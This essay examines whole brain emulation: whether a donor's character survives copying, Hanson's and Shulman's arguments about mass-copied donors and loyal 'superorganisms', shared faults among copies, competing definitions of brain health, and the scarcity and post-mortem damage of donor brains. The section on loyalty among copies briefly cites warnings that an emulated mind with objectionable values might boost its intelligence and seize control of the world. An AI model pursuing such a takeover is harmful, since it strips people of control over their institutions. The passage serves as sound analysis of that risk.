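People who expect a kind donor to yield a kind emulation rely on three assumptions. The first is that character, a set of dispositions to feel and act in particular ways in particular circumstances, depends on the brain's causal workings. The second is that the scan and the conversion rules will capture the parts and effects that matter. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation* (2022), a philosophy paper, says the grander hopes for emulation depend on a condition of this kind, that reproducing the connectome would reproduce the brain's functional properties. The third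 assumption is that the builders will supply bodily signals and surroundings in which the donor's dispositions would show themselves as usual.

If all of that holds, the emulation starts with the donor's character. It will keep that character only if experience and editing change it slowly. The safest step in the argument is from one emulation to many, because computers can copy a file exactly, so every copy of a saved state begins with the same dispositions.

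Most neuroscientists would accept that dispositions depend on the brain. The assumption that an emulation would capture what matters about the brain is unproven, even for worms. The assumption that character lasts is easier to examine, since Hanson, Shulman and others have considered what would happen to an emulation once it was running.

Copies diverge only if something differs between them. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) describes deterministic emulations that live in identical simulated worlds and use the same pre-generated random numbers, so their lives would never diverge. Working copies would meet different people and do different jobs, so their words and actions would soon differ. Their character should change much more slowly, since an ordinary person's words and moods vary from hour to hour, yet friends recognise the same temperament after twenty years.

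Hanson suspects that copies would try to be different from one another. He claims that identical twins who live together differ more than those who grow up apart, and infers that one of a million copies would try even harder to stand out, including in its values. All the copies would still be reacting against the same childhood.

Moving to a new environment could change more. Hanson thinks emulations with even crude fingers and eyes or ears might find life worth living, and could support themselves by writing novels or doing mathematics. But a donor who was even-tempered in a comfortable life has never had to cope with losing a body, a home and a family, or with knowing that someone else controls the off switch. The emulation's reaction would come from dispositions the donor already had, though perhaps nobody, including the donor, had ever seen them.

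Changing an emulation's speed would make no difference to it if its body and whole environment changed speed too, because the same states would follow in the same order. Problems would arise when it dealt with anything slower. Hanson describes a robotic body about 7 millimetres tall for a mind running some 260 times faster than a human's. For that mind, a ten-second pause in a conversation with an ordinary person would last 43 minutes, so it would have little reason to talk to such people. It would also live through 260 years, and could change over that time, in each calendar year. If minds do wear out after a few centuries, this one could do so within a couple of calendar years.

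Deliberate editing is the most direct way to make an emulation differ from its donor. Hanson expected that experimenters would at first have only crude methods, such as the software equivalent of psychoactive drugs or even torture, and could repeat an experiment from an identical starting point. He did not advocate such experiments but thought someone would try them if they worked. Shulman describes altering the software of many copies to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, then keeping the few that improve and deleting the others. He expects most alterations to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill.

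Editors working in this way would try variations on one donor's mind without understanding how it works. After many rounds the result might be very unlike the donor, but the donor would still have determined where the search began and which changes were easy to find.

### Hanson's argument that a few donors would dominate

Because an emulation can be copied, the choice of donor matters to whole economies. Kent points out that making *N* copies of one emulation would probably take fewer resources than scanning *N* people. Engineers would also have to optimise the software only once. Hanson thinks competition between workers would make copies of a few donors an even larger share of the population.

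He asks the reader to imagine an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more of her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. The copy could borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. It would not need a childhood or law school. As long as wages exceed the minimum, she can keep agreeing, and each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes wages down.

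Suppose that the hardware for an upload costs $10,000 a year and that contract lawyers earn $100,000. Ana would accept life as a copy for $60,000 a year, and Ben would accept it for $15,000. Both make copies of themselves until the wage falls to $60,000, when Ana stops. Ben continues until it falls to $15,000, and by then most contract lawyers are copies of him. The most copied person need not be the one who would accept the lowest wage, because clients pay for contracts, not hours. A lawyer who worked five times as fast as Ben could insist on $60,000 a year and still charge less per contract.

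Hanson concludes that selection would favour capable people who would work for low wages and who value life even when it is hard. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out candidates with the most extreme and pliable values. If no upload was trained in a profession, copies would learn it if the wage justified the cost. He thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an upload, or if hardware was cheap enough to run the earliest uploads very fast.

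This argument gives no reason to prefer health as such. A disorder that left a donor productive and willing to work would not count against them, and one that made them work compulsively might even count in their favor.

The argument assumes that human-level labour stays valuable because artificial intelligence is harder to build than emulations. Hanson defended this assumption in a talk on *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a society of emulations, or "ems". He had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far the field had moved towards human-level ability in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way, and at that pace the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Large language models, which now draft contracts and write software, came after the researchers answered, so those answers no longer give much reason to expect emulations first.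 Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, finds it plausible that AI not modelled on brains will come earlier and prevent an era of emulations.

Even if an emulation economy arrived, it might be brief. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon argues that emulation is not a stable end state. Hanson agrees that the era would end once people built competitive AI or learned to redesign minds, but says it could feel very long to emulations running at high speed.

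Economists have objections that do not depend on AI. A review on the economics site Econlib (2016) accepts emulation for the sake of argument but finds the reasoning in Hanson's book insufficiently rigorous. Hanson concedes that a large family of copies would think too much alike to do well in creative trades, but he expects a standardised worker to have an advantage in trades like contract law, where reputation matters. Concentration also depends heavily on the cost of scanning, because if thousands of people could afford to become uploads, each trade would have many more candidates close to the best one.

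Hanson argues that if governments restricted copying, uploads would appear in another country or in secret. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, an online guide to part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one reader proposes that the law treat each family of copies as a single citizen, with one vote and one basic income. A family that made more copies would then have to divide the same income among more members. Another reader answers that families who chose to be numerous and poor would still make up most of the population. The proposal might protect everyone else's income, but it would not stop a few donors from becoming the ancestors of most minds.

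### Values and loyalty among copies

Hanson's lawyer looks after her own interests, but Shulman thinks competition would favour emulations that are more attached to their group. He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could delete its members after each task without resistance, which would make the method of saving peak states far more practical.

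All copies of a saved state start with the same motives and loyalties. An employer or a government could therefore test some copies at length, stage situations to see what they do, inspect their software, and then trust fresh copies of the same state. Experience might change a copy's values, so Shulman suggests deleting each copy after a short period of work and replacing it with a new one from the tested state.

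Shulman expects some donors to accept these terms already. Many people who have thought about personal identity believe that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and someone with that view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier willing to die for a country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies continued the soldier's projects. He also argues that self-interest could create group loyalty. If an emulation expects to become two copies and cares equally about both, it has a reason to make them care equally about each other. He expects the best candidates for copying to combine productivity with suitable values and views about identity.

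A donor's values could then spread through an entire state. Shulman imagines billions of copies staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all think alike, and notes that they could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime. He also cites Bostrom's warnings that an emulation with objectionable values might increase its own intelligence and take control of the world, or that unrestrained competition might remove happiness and humour from the minds that survive. Shulman thinks superorganisms would make the takeover more likely and the unrestrained competition less likely, and he recommends carefully selecting and testing the first emulations.

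Bostrom and Shulman emphasize the risk of exploitation in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). If employers want compliance, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous underclass, and each copy's consent would not reliably protect it. If someone could mass-produce minds that support any given cause, societies would have to regulate their creation or give up the rule of one person, one vote.

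Readers of *Superintelligence 18* disagree about how unusual such a donor would have to be. One argues that if many people would accept their copies working for low wages, employers would hardly need to select for them. Another suggests looking for egoists who don't identify with their copies at all, since they would agree to almost anything on the copies' behalf. That would be a poor way to choose a donor, because each copy would inherit the egoism and have to live with the agreement.

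Hanson doubts that shared values would help so much. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that organisms and small teams share values closely and nations only loosely, which suggests that agreement gets harder to maintain at larger scales. Copies that adapt to different jobs may adapt their values too, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that kept returning to a single saved state would innovate less. Hanson adds that property rights and contracts already secure most of the gains from coordination, and that an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. He concedes that workers in the same trade would often be copies of one highly trained emulation, which would make cooperation somewhat easier.

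The two authors disagree mostly about scale. Both expect large groups of workers with one donor's values, but Hanson denies that such a group would grow to run a civilisation.

### When every copy has the same fault

Groups of people often correct one another's mistakes. Suppose that eleven judges decide a case by majority vote, and that each is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, and the chance of that is

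*P* = Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11 − *k*), summed from *k* = 6 to *k* = 11,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of eleven. The total is about 0.92, so the panel is right 92 per cent of the time.

If the panel instead consists of eleven identical copies of one judge, all shown the same evidence, and nothing else differs between them, they all reach the same verdict. The majority is then right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge, and the copies' agreement is no extra evidence that the verdict is correct.

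Giving the copies different evidence can help a great deal. If their mistakes came only from gaps in the evidence, and each copy examined a separate, equally informative part of the case, their errors could be as independent as those of different people, and the majority would again be right 92 per cent of the time. Different training might have a similar effect, for instance if one copy had spent ten years on fraud cases and another on medical negligence.

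Neither remedy removes a mistake that comes from the template, the scan that all the copies are made from. Suppose the donor had an undetected illness that leads every copy to the wrong verdict in the same 20 per cent of cases, whatever evidence it sees. In the other 80 per cent, each copy is right 87.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each copy is still right 70 per cent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7). The majority is almost always right in the unaffected cases and always wrong in the affected ones, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time.

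| Panel of eleven, each judge right 70% of the time | Majority right |
|---|---|
| Different people with independent errors | 92% |
| Identical copies with the same evidence | 70% |
| Copies with separate evidence and independent errors | 92% |
| Copies with separate evidence and a shared fault in 20% of cases | 80% |

Enlarging the panel would not correct the shared fault. A panel of 101 independent people would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but 101 copies with the fault would still be right only 80 per cent of the time. Comparing the copies with each other would not expose the fault either, because they would agree most firmly in the cases they got wrong. The builders would need an outside standard, such as cases with known answers, judges from other donors, or records of how the donor reasoned before falling ill.

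Shulman's method of replacing each copy with a fresh one from a saved state could make matters worse. It would keep copies from drifting away from the tested original, but if a few had learned from experience to compensate for the fault, replacing them would erase that learning.

Copying also changes how the risk of illness is spread across a workforce. Suppose one person in a hundred has a condition that every available test misses. Among 1,000 workers with different brains, about ten would have it. If all 1,000 were copies of one randomly chosen person, there would be a 99 per cent chance that none had it and a 1 per cent chance that all of them did. If 24 donors, roughly Hanson's "few dozen", each supplied an equal share of the workforce, there would be about a 21 per cent chance that at least one donor had the condition, and each affected donor's copies would make up about 4 per cent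 of the workers.

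## What counts as a healthy source brain

Screening donors for illness requires a definition of illness, and people call a brain unhealthy for at least four reasons. It may have damaged tissue, such as a scar, a tumour or an area of dead cells. It may function badly, for instance by producing seizures or failing to store new memories. Its owner may have a psychiatric diagnosis, which clinicians base mostly on symptoms and behaviour because they have no reliable scan or blood test for conditions such as depression. Or its owner may have a character or values that other people find bad, such as cruelty or fanaticism.

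Any of these can occur without the others. Many old people have small scars from strokes they never noticed. Most people with depression have no lesion that a radiologist could find, and many cruel people have no diagnosis. The differences matter to an emulation's builders because a synapse-level scan would show a scar, but nobody knows what cruelty looks like in a connectome.

A person with a healthy brain can also be ill. The philosopher Christopher Boorse (2024) argues that medicine has no boundary between disease of a part and disease of the organism, because every diagnosis applies to the whole individual. People choosing a source brain need such a boundary, since the builders would copy only the brain and supply the rest themselves. The boundary isn't always sharp, because a failing liver lets toxins build up that cloud thinking, and years of pain can leave lasting changes in the brain.

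### Health as typical function

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, tried to define health without any value judgements. His definition has four parts:

1. The reference class is a natural group of organisms that share a functional design, specifically one age group of one sex of one species.
2. A part's normal function is whatever it typically contributes, within that class, to an individual's survival and reproduction.
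3. A member of the class is healthy if every internal part is ready to perform all its normal functions when the usual occasions arise, with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more functional abilities below typical efficiency.

Later in the paper he widens the last part to include any limit that environmental agents place on a function. Otherwise, lungs irritated by pollution would count as healthy as long as everyone's were irritated.

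Boorse counts efficiency as "typical" if it falls within or above a central range of the population, and he admits that the cut-off is a convention. Cowpox is a disease on this account even when it saves a person from smallpox. He set mental health aside in this paper because its applications are controversial, and dealt with it elsewhere. He also distinguishes disease from illness, which is roughly a disease serious enough to incapacitate someone. This distinction is useful for judging source brains because a scan would copy a fault in the donor's memory circuits whether or not the donor had noticed it.

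Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues against Boorse that no facts determine which reference classes to use. If heavy drinkers were a reference class, their damaged livers would be typical and therefore healthy. Boorse cannot exclude that class because heavy drinkers are ill, since his definition would then be circular. He also cannot appeal to natural or uniform groups, since people with Down's syndrome share a genetic cause and recognisable features just as men do. Kingma uses homosexuality as a test case. Compared with all men, a gay man has less than typical reproductive function, so Boorse's account makes homosexuality a disease. Adding sexual orientation to the list of reference classes makes it healthy. She concludes that the account is free of value judgements only once the classes are fixed, and that fixing them requires a value judgement.

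Copying would make this problem worse. If a billion emulations came from one chronically anxious donor, chronic anxiety would be typical of emulations, so anyone assessing the donor would have to compare the donor with biological humans. They would also have to choose an environment in which to measure function. Hausman (2014), refining Boorse's account, proposes a benchmark environment, but a brain that works well in ordinary human life might work badly in the environment the builders provide.

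### Disorder as harmful dysfunction

In papers from 1992 and 1993, Jerome Wakefield proposed that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept* (Lilienfeld and Marino, 1995) quotes him as defining a dysfunction as the "failure of a mechanism in the person to perform a natural function" for which natural selection designed it. Harm is a matter of values and depends on whether society judges the condition undesirable. So a harmless dysfunction is not a disorder, and neither is a trait that society dislikes but that involves no failed mechanism.

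Lilienfeld and Marino's main objection is that natural selection probably never designed many mental abilities. Arithmetic, for example, may be a by-product of more general abilities. Neurologists treat acalculia, the loss of the ability to calculate, as a disorder, but if selection did not design anyone to calculate, no designed function has failed. They argue that this holds even though selection shaped the underlying brain systems, because it shaped them for something else. The objection is weaker when an injury also damages an older ability, such as spatial reasoning, as many injuries would. But it matters for choosing donors, because builders would often want skills like reading, mathematics and programming, which are too recent for selection to have designed.

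Lilienfeld and Marino add that evolution rarely gives everyone the same set point. People vary widely in how anxious they get, for example, so there is no single level set by evolution against which to measure a failure. They conclude that "disorder" is a category with clear central examples and fuzzy boundaries, of the kind the psychologist Eleanor Rosch described.

Wakefield's harm condition has its own critics. Boorse points to emphysema, type 1 diabetes and coronary atherosclerosis, which doctors regard as diseases even in their early stages, before the patient feels anything. In a volume of criticism that Fagerberg (2023) reviews, the philosopher Rachel Cooper challenges the idea that harm is whatever society disvalues. With an emulation, it would not be obvious whether the relevant society was the donor's or the one in which the emulation lived.

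### Harm that comes from the setting

The physician J. A. Ryle argued in 1947 that what is normal depends on a person's work and surroundings. In his example, which Boorse quotes, a short, stocky Durham coal miner has a poor physique, partly from childhood malnutrition, but is probably better suited to life underground than a robust police recruit.

In 1976 a British disability group, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, distinguished impairment from disability. An impairment is a missing or defective limb, organ or bodily mechanism. A disability is the disadvantage that results when a society takes little or no account of people with impairments. On this view, a flight of stairs disables a wheelchair user. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that being physically disabled does not by itself make a person worse off, although it often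 does in a world arranged for people who aren't disabled. Writers on neurodiversity apply similar ideas to minds. They regard conditions such as autism and dyslexia as part of ordinary human variation, and attribute much of the distress associated with them to noise, misunderstanding and the strain of hiding one's differences.

The main objection is that some harms would remain in any setting. Even in the most accessible and tolerant society, severe chronic pain would hurt and people would still have seizures. Many scholars in this tradition agree, so the dispute is often about how much of the harm the setting causes. Boorse instead objects that Ryle's example would dismay a miners' union lawyer, because an employer could argue that a condition is not a disease if it helps someone do a job.

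This approach changes more than the other two when the subject is an emulation. An autistic woman who finds crowded offices painful cannot do much about other people's noise, but her emulation would hear only what its builders sent it. The builders could remove a great deal of distress without changing the emulation, and they would be directly responsible for any distress the setting still caused.

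### Six possible donors

The table applies the three accounts to six imagined donors.

| Possible donor | Typical function | Harmful dysfunction | Harm from the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person dying of cancer outside the brain | Diseased person, normal brain | Disordered person, no brain disorder | Mostly irrelevant to the brain |
| Epilepsy patient with one small lesion | Disease | Disorder | Explains stigma, not seizures |
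| Productive scientist with bipolar disorder | Probably a disease | Probably a disorder | Explains part of the harm |
| Autistic adult | Depends on the function and the reference class | Depends on whether a mechanism has failed | Explains much of the harm for many people |
| Old person with Alzheimer changes and no symptoms | Often normal for that age | Not a disorder without harm | No harm yet |
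| Person with psychopathic traits and no visible lesion | Possibly healthy | Harmful, but dysfunction unproven | Explains little, since others suffer the harm |

A cancer patient is the easiest case. If the tumour has not spread to the brain and treatment has not affected the brain, the emulation would not include the disease. Damage from dying is a separate problem.

Boorse counts the epilepsy patient's brain as diseased even if almost all of it works perfectly, because his account requires each part to function at every usual location. For a donor, the size of the fault may matter more than whether the brain counts as diseased. Someone with one small lesion may have two seizures a year but also an excellent memory and a settled character.

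On Boorse's account, a long list of publications does not prove that the scientist is healthy, because disease is separate from overall output. A strong man weakened by Addison's disease, a hormone deficiency, may still lift at least as much as a healthy man of ordinary strength. Similarly, a gifted scientist might lose months to depression and still publish more than her colleagues. It is harder to establish whether her moods result from a failed mechanism. Lilienfeld and Marino cite researchers who regard mood disorders as extremes of ordinary personality dimensions. If they are right, someone has to choose where disorder begins. A regular routine and an understanding employer might prevent some of the harm, but severe mania and suicidal depression are dangerous almost anywhere.

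The accounts differ most on the autistic adult. Boorse's account compares an autistic man with other men of his age, and he may fall below their typical range at reading other people's expressions. He might not if autistic men were their own reference class, and Kingma objects that Boorse has no factual ground for refusing them one. Wakefield's account requires evidence that a mechanism has failed to do what it evolved to do, which is hard to get for something as varied as autism. The setting explains much of the harm for some autistic people and much less for others, such as those who injure themselves or never learn to speak. A diagnosis of autism is therefore little help in judging whether a particular person would be a suitable donor.

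Age makes it harder to classify Alzheimer's as a disease. *Brain aging and Alzheimer's disease, a perspective from non-human primates*, a 2024 review, reports that about 85 per cent of people have neurofibrillary tangles, clumps of abnormal protein inside neurons, at 65, and about 98 per cent at 80. On Boorse's account, a nearly universal condition can be a disease if it affects different places in different people, as tooth decay does. But tangles tend to start in the same few regions, so on his account they are typical of an 80-year-old and therefore normal, unless an environmental agent causes them. Alzheimer researchers often use a different standard. *Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, describes a 2018 framework under which people can count as having the disease on the basis of biological markers alone, while their thinking is still intact.

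The amount of abnormal protein also matters. *Verbal memory formation across PET-based Braak stages of tau accumulation* used brain scans to sort living people into stages of tau accumulation. Of the people in the two earliest stages, 76 per cent were older adults with no cognitive impairment, while 72 per cent of those in the two latest had a diagnosis of probable Alzheimer disease. An old donor with early changes could therefore supply a capable mind. Whether the emulation would later decline depends on whether its software reproduced the process that spreads tau tangles.

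The person with psychopathic traits might be healthy by all of these definitions and still be the most dangerous of the six to copy. Callousness does not obviously reduce anyone's chances of surviving or having children, and some evolutionary psychologists have suggested that selection favoured it in a minority of people. If they are right, no mechanism has failed, however much society dislikes the result.

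### How few people would meet a strict standard

Boorse accepts that complete freedom from disease is utopian, because virtually everyone has some disease processes. Two large studies suggest that few people would qualify if builders required a donor with no history of mental disorder and no trace of brain pathology.

*Longitudinal Assessment of Mental Health Disorders and Comorbidities Across 4 Decades* (Caspi, Houts and colleagues, 2020) reports on 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Health professionals interviewed them at nine ages from 11 to 45 about their symptoms over the past year, without knowing the results of earlier interviews. Of the 1,013 people with mental health data, 869 (86 per cent) met the criteria for a disorder at least once and 144 never did.

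At each assessment from age 18 onwards, between 44 and 51 per cent of participants met the criteria. Excluding people with a current disorder would therefore have ruled out about half the cohort at any assessment, and also excluding those with a past disorder would have ruled out most of the rest by middle age. The interviews covered only nine years, so they may have missed some short episodes between those years.

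The 86 per cent figure includes tobacco dependence and simple phobias, and only 83 participants had ever received inpatient psychiatric treatment. The figure therefore does not mean that nearly everyone becomes seriously ill. The cohort was 93 per cent white and came from one city, although Caspi and colleagues report that studies in other countries have found similar lifetime rates.

People in the cohort often moved between disorders, and 85 per cent of those who ever had one eventually had more than one kind. This matters if builders accept donors whose only disorder is mild, because a donor with only a phobia at 21 might have depression by 38. Nobody knows whether an emulation made from a scan at 21 would follow the same path.

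The standard is even harder to meet when applied to tissue. Braak, Thal and colleagues (2011), in *Stages of the pathologic process in Alzheimer disease*, looked for abnormal forms of tau, the protein in neurofibrillary tangles, in 2,332 brains from people aged 1 to 100 who were not selected for any disease. A silver stain found none in 342 brains, but only 10 of those were still negative when retested with an antibody. The other 2,322, 99.6 per cent of the total, contained some abnormal tau. In 58 of them it appeared only beneath the cortex, mostly in a small cluster of brainstem cells called the locus coeruleus.

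Amyloid plaques, the other main sign of Alzheimer disease, were less common. Braak and colleagues found them in 1,031 brains (44.2 per cent). The share rose from 4 per cent among people in their forties to 75 per cent among those in their nineties.

In *The pathological process underlying Alzheimer's disease in individuals under thirty*, Braak and Del Tredici (2011) found tau in 38 of 42 people aged 4 to 29. Researchers disagree about what it means. In a later paper, Braak and Del Tredici argue that tau without plaques can be an early stage of the Alzheimer process. Claudiu Bandea, commenting on the work of Braak and colleagues on the website Alzforum, hypothesises that the early changes are normal and belong to the brain's immune defences. Whichever side is right, a change found in nearly every brain is a poor reason to reject a donor.

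A standard that allowed early tau would be much easier to meet. *The prevalence of chronic traumatic encephalopathy in a historical epilepsy post-mortem collection* compares three autopsy series, and in each, fewer than 6 per cent of people aged 21 to 40 had reached the advanced stages.

Combining strict tests could leave builders with very few candidates. If 14 per cent of people reach 45 with no mental disorder, 0.4 per cent have no abnormal tau, and the two are independent, roughly 6 people in 10,000 would pass both tests. The true figure could be quite different, because the samples differed in age and country and nobody has checked for independence. Builders would also have to exclude people with old head injuries, small strokes or any other condition on their list, and then find a willing donor with the skills they wanted.

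### Healthy enough for a purpose

A more usable standard is that a source brain is healthy enough if an emulation built from it could do what its builders intend and would find its own life worth living.

The first half of this definition lets the standard vary. A neurologist who wants to test epilepsy treatments needs a brain that has seizures. If the scientist with bipolar disorder wants a backup of herself, she has to use her own brain, even if healthier donors are available. A company that plans to make a million copies has reason to be stricter, because every copy would share the donor's faults. The old person with early Alzheimer's changes might be a fine source for an emulation that answers historians' questions, but a riskier one for an emulation that has to keep learning for centuries.

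Without the second half, the definition would permit the abuse that worried Boorse in the case of the miner. Suppose a donor's compulsions drive him to work sixteen hours a day in constant fear of having made a mistake. An employer might consider his brain ideal, but it is not healthy enough unless his emulation would find that life worth living. The same condition applies to the neurologist, whose emulated patient would have to live with the seizures between tests.

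Boorse would probably deny that this is a definition of health. He notes that doctors have no concept of a condition that is pathological for one person in one environment, though it makes sense to call a condition bad for that person there. He also recommends that people who favour an ideal of human excellence argue for it openly instead of calling it health. Both points are fair. "Healthy enough" is a judgement about whether a brain suits someone's aims, and builders who use the phrase should not claim medical authority for it.

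The definition does not cover harm to others. An emulation of the person with psychopathic traits might do its job very well and enjoy its life, yet still harm others. Builders would need a separate test of whether a donor was safe to copy, and medical screening could not replace it.

It is also unclear who should judge whether the emulation's life is worth living. No one can ask the emulation before it exists. The donor's opinion of their own life is some evidence, but the donor has a body, a family and a home that the emulation may lack. Once the emulation is running, a fault in its brain might distort its answer. Depression can make a good life seem worthless, and a very compliant person might call almost any life acceptable.

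Finally, somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Builders who are 95 per cent confident that an emulation of a donor would be glad to exist might accept those odds for one emulation but not for a million copies.

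## Why a healthy source brain may not be available

Builders will probably struggle to find even a brain that is healthy enough for their purpose. Scanning destroys the brain, and nobody may lawfully kill a healthy person for a scan, so the early donors will be people who are dying or already dead. Most of them are old or ill, and dying itself damages the brain.

Advocates of brain preservation expect much the same. Hayworth (2018), in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, imagines someone who learns in 2030 that they have early Alzheimer's disease. Two years later, before the worst of the decline, doctors end the patient's life with a procedure that preserves the brain, and technicians emulate it in 2098. Healthy people volunteer only once emulation has become routine. If this order is right, the shortage of healthy brains will be worst when builders are making their first templates.

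### Ways around the argument

No scan that leaves the donor alive is foreseeable, although one would defeat the argument. X-rays can pass through a whole head, but imaging tissue finely enough to see synapses exposes it to millions of gray, and a whole-body dose of about 5 gray is usually fatal. Zanichelli and colleagues describe X-ray microscopy as still emerging even for dead tissue. Surgeons remove small pieces of brain from living patients, including healthy tissue that lies in the way of a tumour or a scar, but they could not collect a whole brain this way.

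Laws on assisted dying vary more than the argument implies. Oregon lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to adults who have six months or less to live, can make their own decisions and can take the drugs themselves. *Nectome*, an essay by a prospective customer of the brain preservation company of that name, counts more than a dozen US jurisdictions where such help is available. Dutch and Belgian doctors may end the life of a patient who is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, even if the patient is not close to death.

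Switzerland comes closest to letting a healthy person volunteer. Its criminal code punishes people who assist a suicide only if they act from selfish motives, and it does not require the person who dies to be ill. But Swiss medical guidelines reject assistance for healthy people, and a court might well decide that a company that wanted to sell the emulation had a selfish motive. The authorities also investigate each assisted suicide, which could delay preservation.

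Reformers mostly want to help patients. Minerva and Sandberg (2017), in *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, argue that ending a terminal patient's life in the hope of extending it later differs ethically from euthanasia, and that the law could permit it even where euthanasia is a crime. Their first example is Thomas Donaldson, whose doctors found a malignant brain tumour in 1988. He asked the California courts to let him be preserved before the tumour destroyed more of his brain, and lost. Such a reform would have helped Donaldson, but it would not have given builders a healthy brain to copy.

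The better hope is a donor with a fatal illness that spares the brain. CHOC, a children's hospital in California, describes a man who died of blood cancer at 20 and gave his brain to a federally funded project that is cataloguing human brain cells. Cancer is the most common illness among people who use Oregon's assisted-dying law. The state recorded 367 deaths under the law in 2023. About 82 per cent of the patients were 65 or older, and about 66 per cent had cancer. If age and diagnosis were unrelated, about 44 of them were younger than 65 and had cancer. If the cancer had reached the brain in a fifth of those 44, 35 would be left. If 14 per cent of the 35 had never had a mental disorder, as in the Dunedin study, about five would remain.

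Five candidates a year in one state is very few, and chemotherapy may have affected some of their brains. But builders who plan to copy a single template might need only one of the five to volunteer. The argument shows that healthy brains will be uncommon among early donors, not that builders cannot get one.

Young people who die suddenly are another possible source. Many who die of an undiagnosed heart condition or a chest injury had healthy brains until then. Others are much less suitable, because an accident injured their head or they overdosed after years of drug use. A coroner or medical examiner usually takes charge of the body after a sudden death, and the brain deteriorates during the investigation. Brain-dead organ donors cannot be used, because their brains have permanently stopped working.

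A long illness gives technicians time to prepare, but it may harm the brain before death. Sudden death avoids that harm but leaves no time for preparation. The best prospect is probably a fairly young cancer patient who chooses the time and place of death. Hospitals in Belgium, the Netherlands and Canada already recover organs within minutes of a medically assisted death, so the timing is feasible.

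### From the last days of life to fixation

In a slow death, brain damage starts before the heart stops. Failing lungs or a weak heart can leave the brain short of oxygen for hours or days. Its cells then make energy without oxygen, which produces lactic acid. Brain banks measure the acidity of the tissue as a rough sign of how much strain the brain was under before death. Infection, fever and small strokes may add to the damage.

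Once the heart stops, the brain's electrical activity fades within about half a minute. Over the next few minutes, neurons run out of ATP, the molecule that powers the pumps in their membranes. These pumps normally keep sodium and calcium out. When they fail, sodium rushes in and water follows, so the neurons swell. Calcium also rushes in and activates enzymes that digest the cell's proteins and membranes.

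The blood vessels then start to block. Swollen cells squeeze the capillaries, and clots form in the still blood. In 1968 Adelbert Ames and colleagues found that after a rabbit's circulation had stopped for several minutes, parts of its brain would not refill with blood even when they restored the pressure. This "no-reflow" effect matters because technicians use the same vessels to deliver preservatives. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many people in the field believe the vessels fail sooner than the structure of the cells. A brain could still contain most of its wiring after an hour or two, but technicians might be unable to distribute fixative evenly through it.

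The enzymes keep working over the following hours. Fine axons break up, and the membranes between neighbouring cells dissolve. Refrigeration slows this but does not stop it.

Finally, technicians preserve the tissue with a chemical fixative. If the blood vessels are open, fixative pumped through them can reach every region within minutes. Otherwise technicians have to immerse the whole brain in fixative, which soaks in from the surface and may take days to reach the middle. The outer cortex can then look well preserved while deeper structures, including parts important for emotion and movement, have decayed.

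All of this is processing damage, and it can resemble donor illness. A broken axon looks like a missing connection, and a swollen synapse looks like a strong one. An emulation's builders could correct for uniform swelling, but blocked vessels make it much worse in some regions than in others.

### What brain banks receive

Brain banks, which collect donated brains for research, have decades of experience with these delays. One of the fastest is in Arizona, where Thomas Beach and colleagues reported in 2015 that they had banked more than 1,600 brains, with a median delay of 3.0 hours between death and autopsy. The donors' median age at death was 82.

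The Allen Human Brain Atlas, a map of gene activity, needed younger and healthier brains. Its six donors were between 24 and 57 years old and had no known history of neurological or psychiatric illness, but their brains reached the researchers 10 to 30 hours after death. This fits the trade-off between a healthy brain and a short delay, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two collections differ in many ways. Both delays are far too long for the best preservation methods.

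Researchers also have trouble getting brains without disease to compare with diseased ones. Neshika Samarasekera and colleagues noted in a 2013 review that shortages of good tissue from both healthy people and patients had held back research. Recruiting healthy older volunteers only partly helps. In 2007 Julie Schneider and colleagues examined the brains of 141 older people who had agreed to yearly check-ups and to donate their brains. Although 91 of them did not have dementia, only 20 of the 141 brains (14 per cent) had no acute or chronic abnormality.

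A brain bank set up in Edinburgh in the 2000s collects brains from people who died suddenly, partly to meet demand for comparison tissue. Staff ask families for permission during the forensic investigation, and most agree. This gives researchers brains from young adults and people who were well until they died, although the wait for an autopsy often lasts a day or more.

A brain used for comparison in disease research only has to be free of the disease under study, and researchers can discard a badly preserved region and use the rest. People building an emulation would need the whole brain, so they would probably have to reject many donors that a brain bank would accept.

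### Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation

Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published a method in 2015 that could remove much of the processing damage. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation combines chemical fixation with cold storage. Hayworth describes how it might work in a hospital:

1. Surgeons open the chest of an anaesthetised patient, connect the main blood vessels to a pump, and wash out the blood with an oxygenated solution.
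2. Within about a minute they add glutaraldehyde, a fixative that binds the proteins in each cell into a mesh. It kills the patient almost instantly and stops decay.
3. Over several hours they gradually add a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, until it makes up about 65 per cent of the solution.
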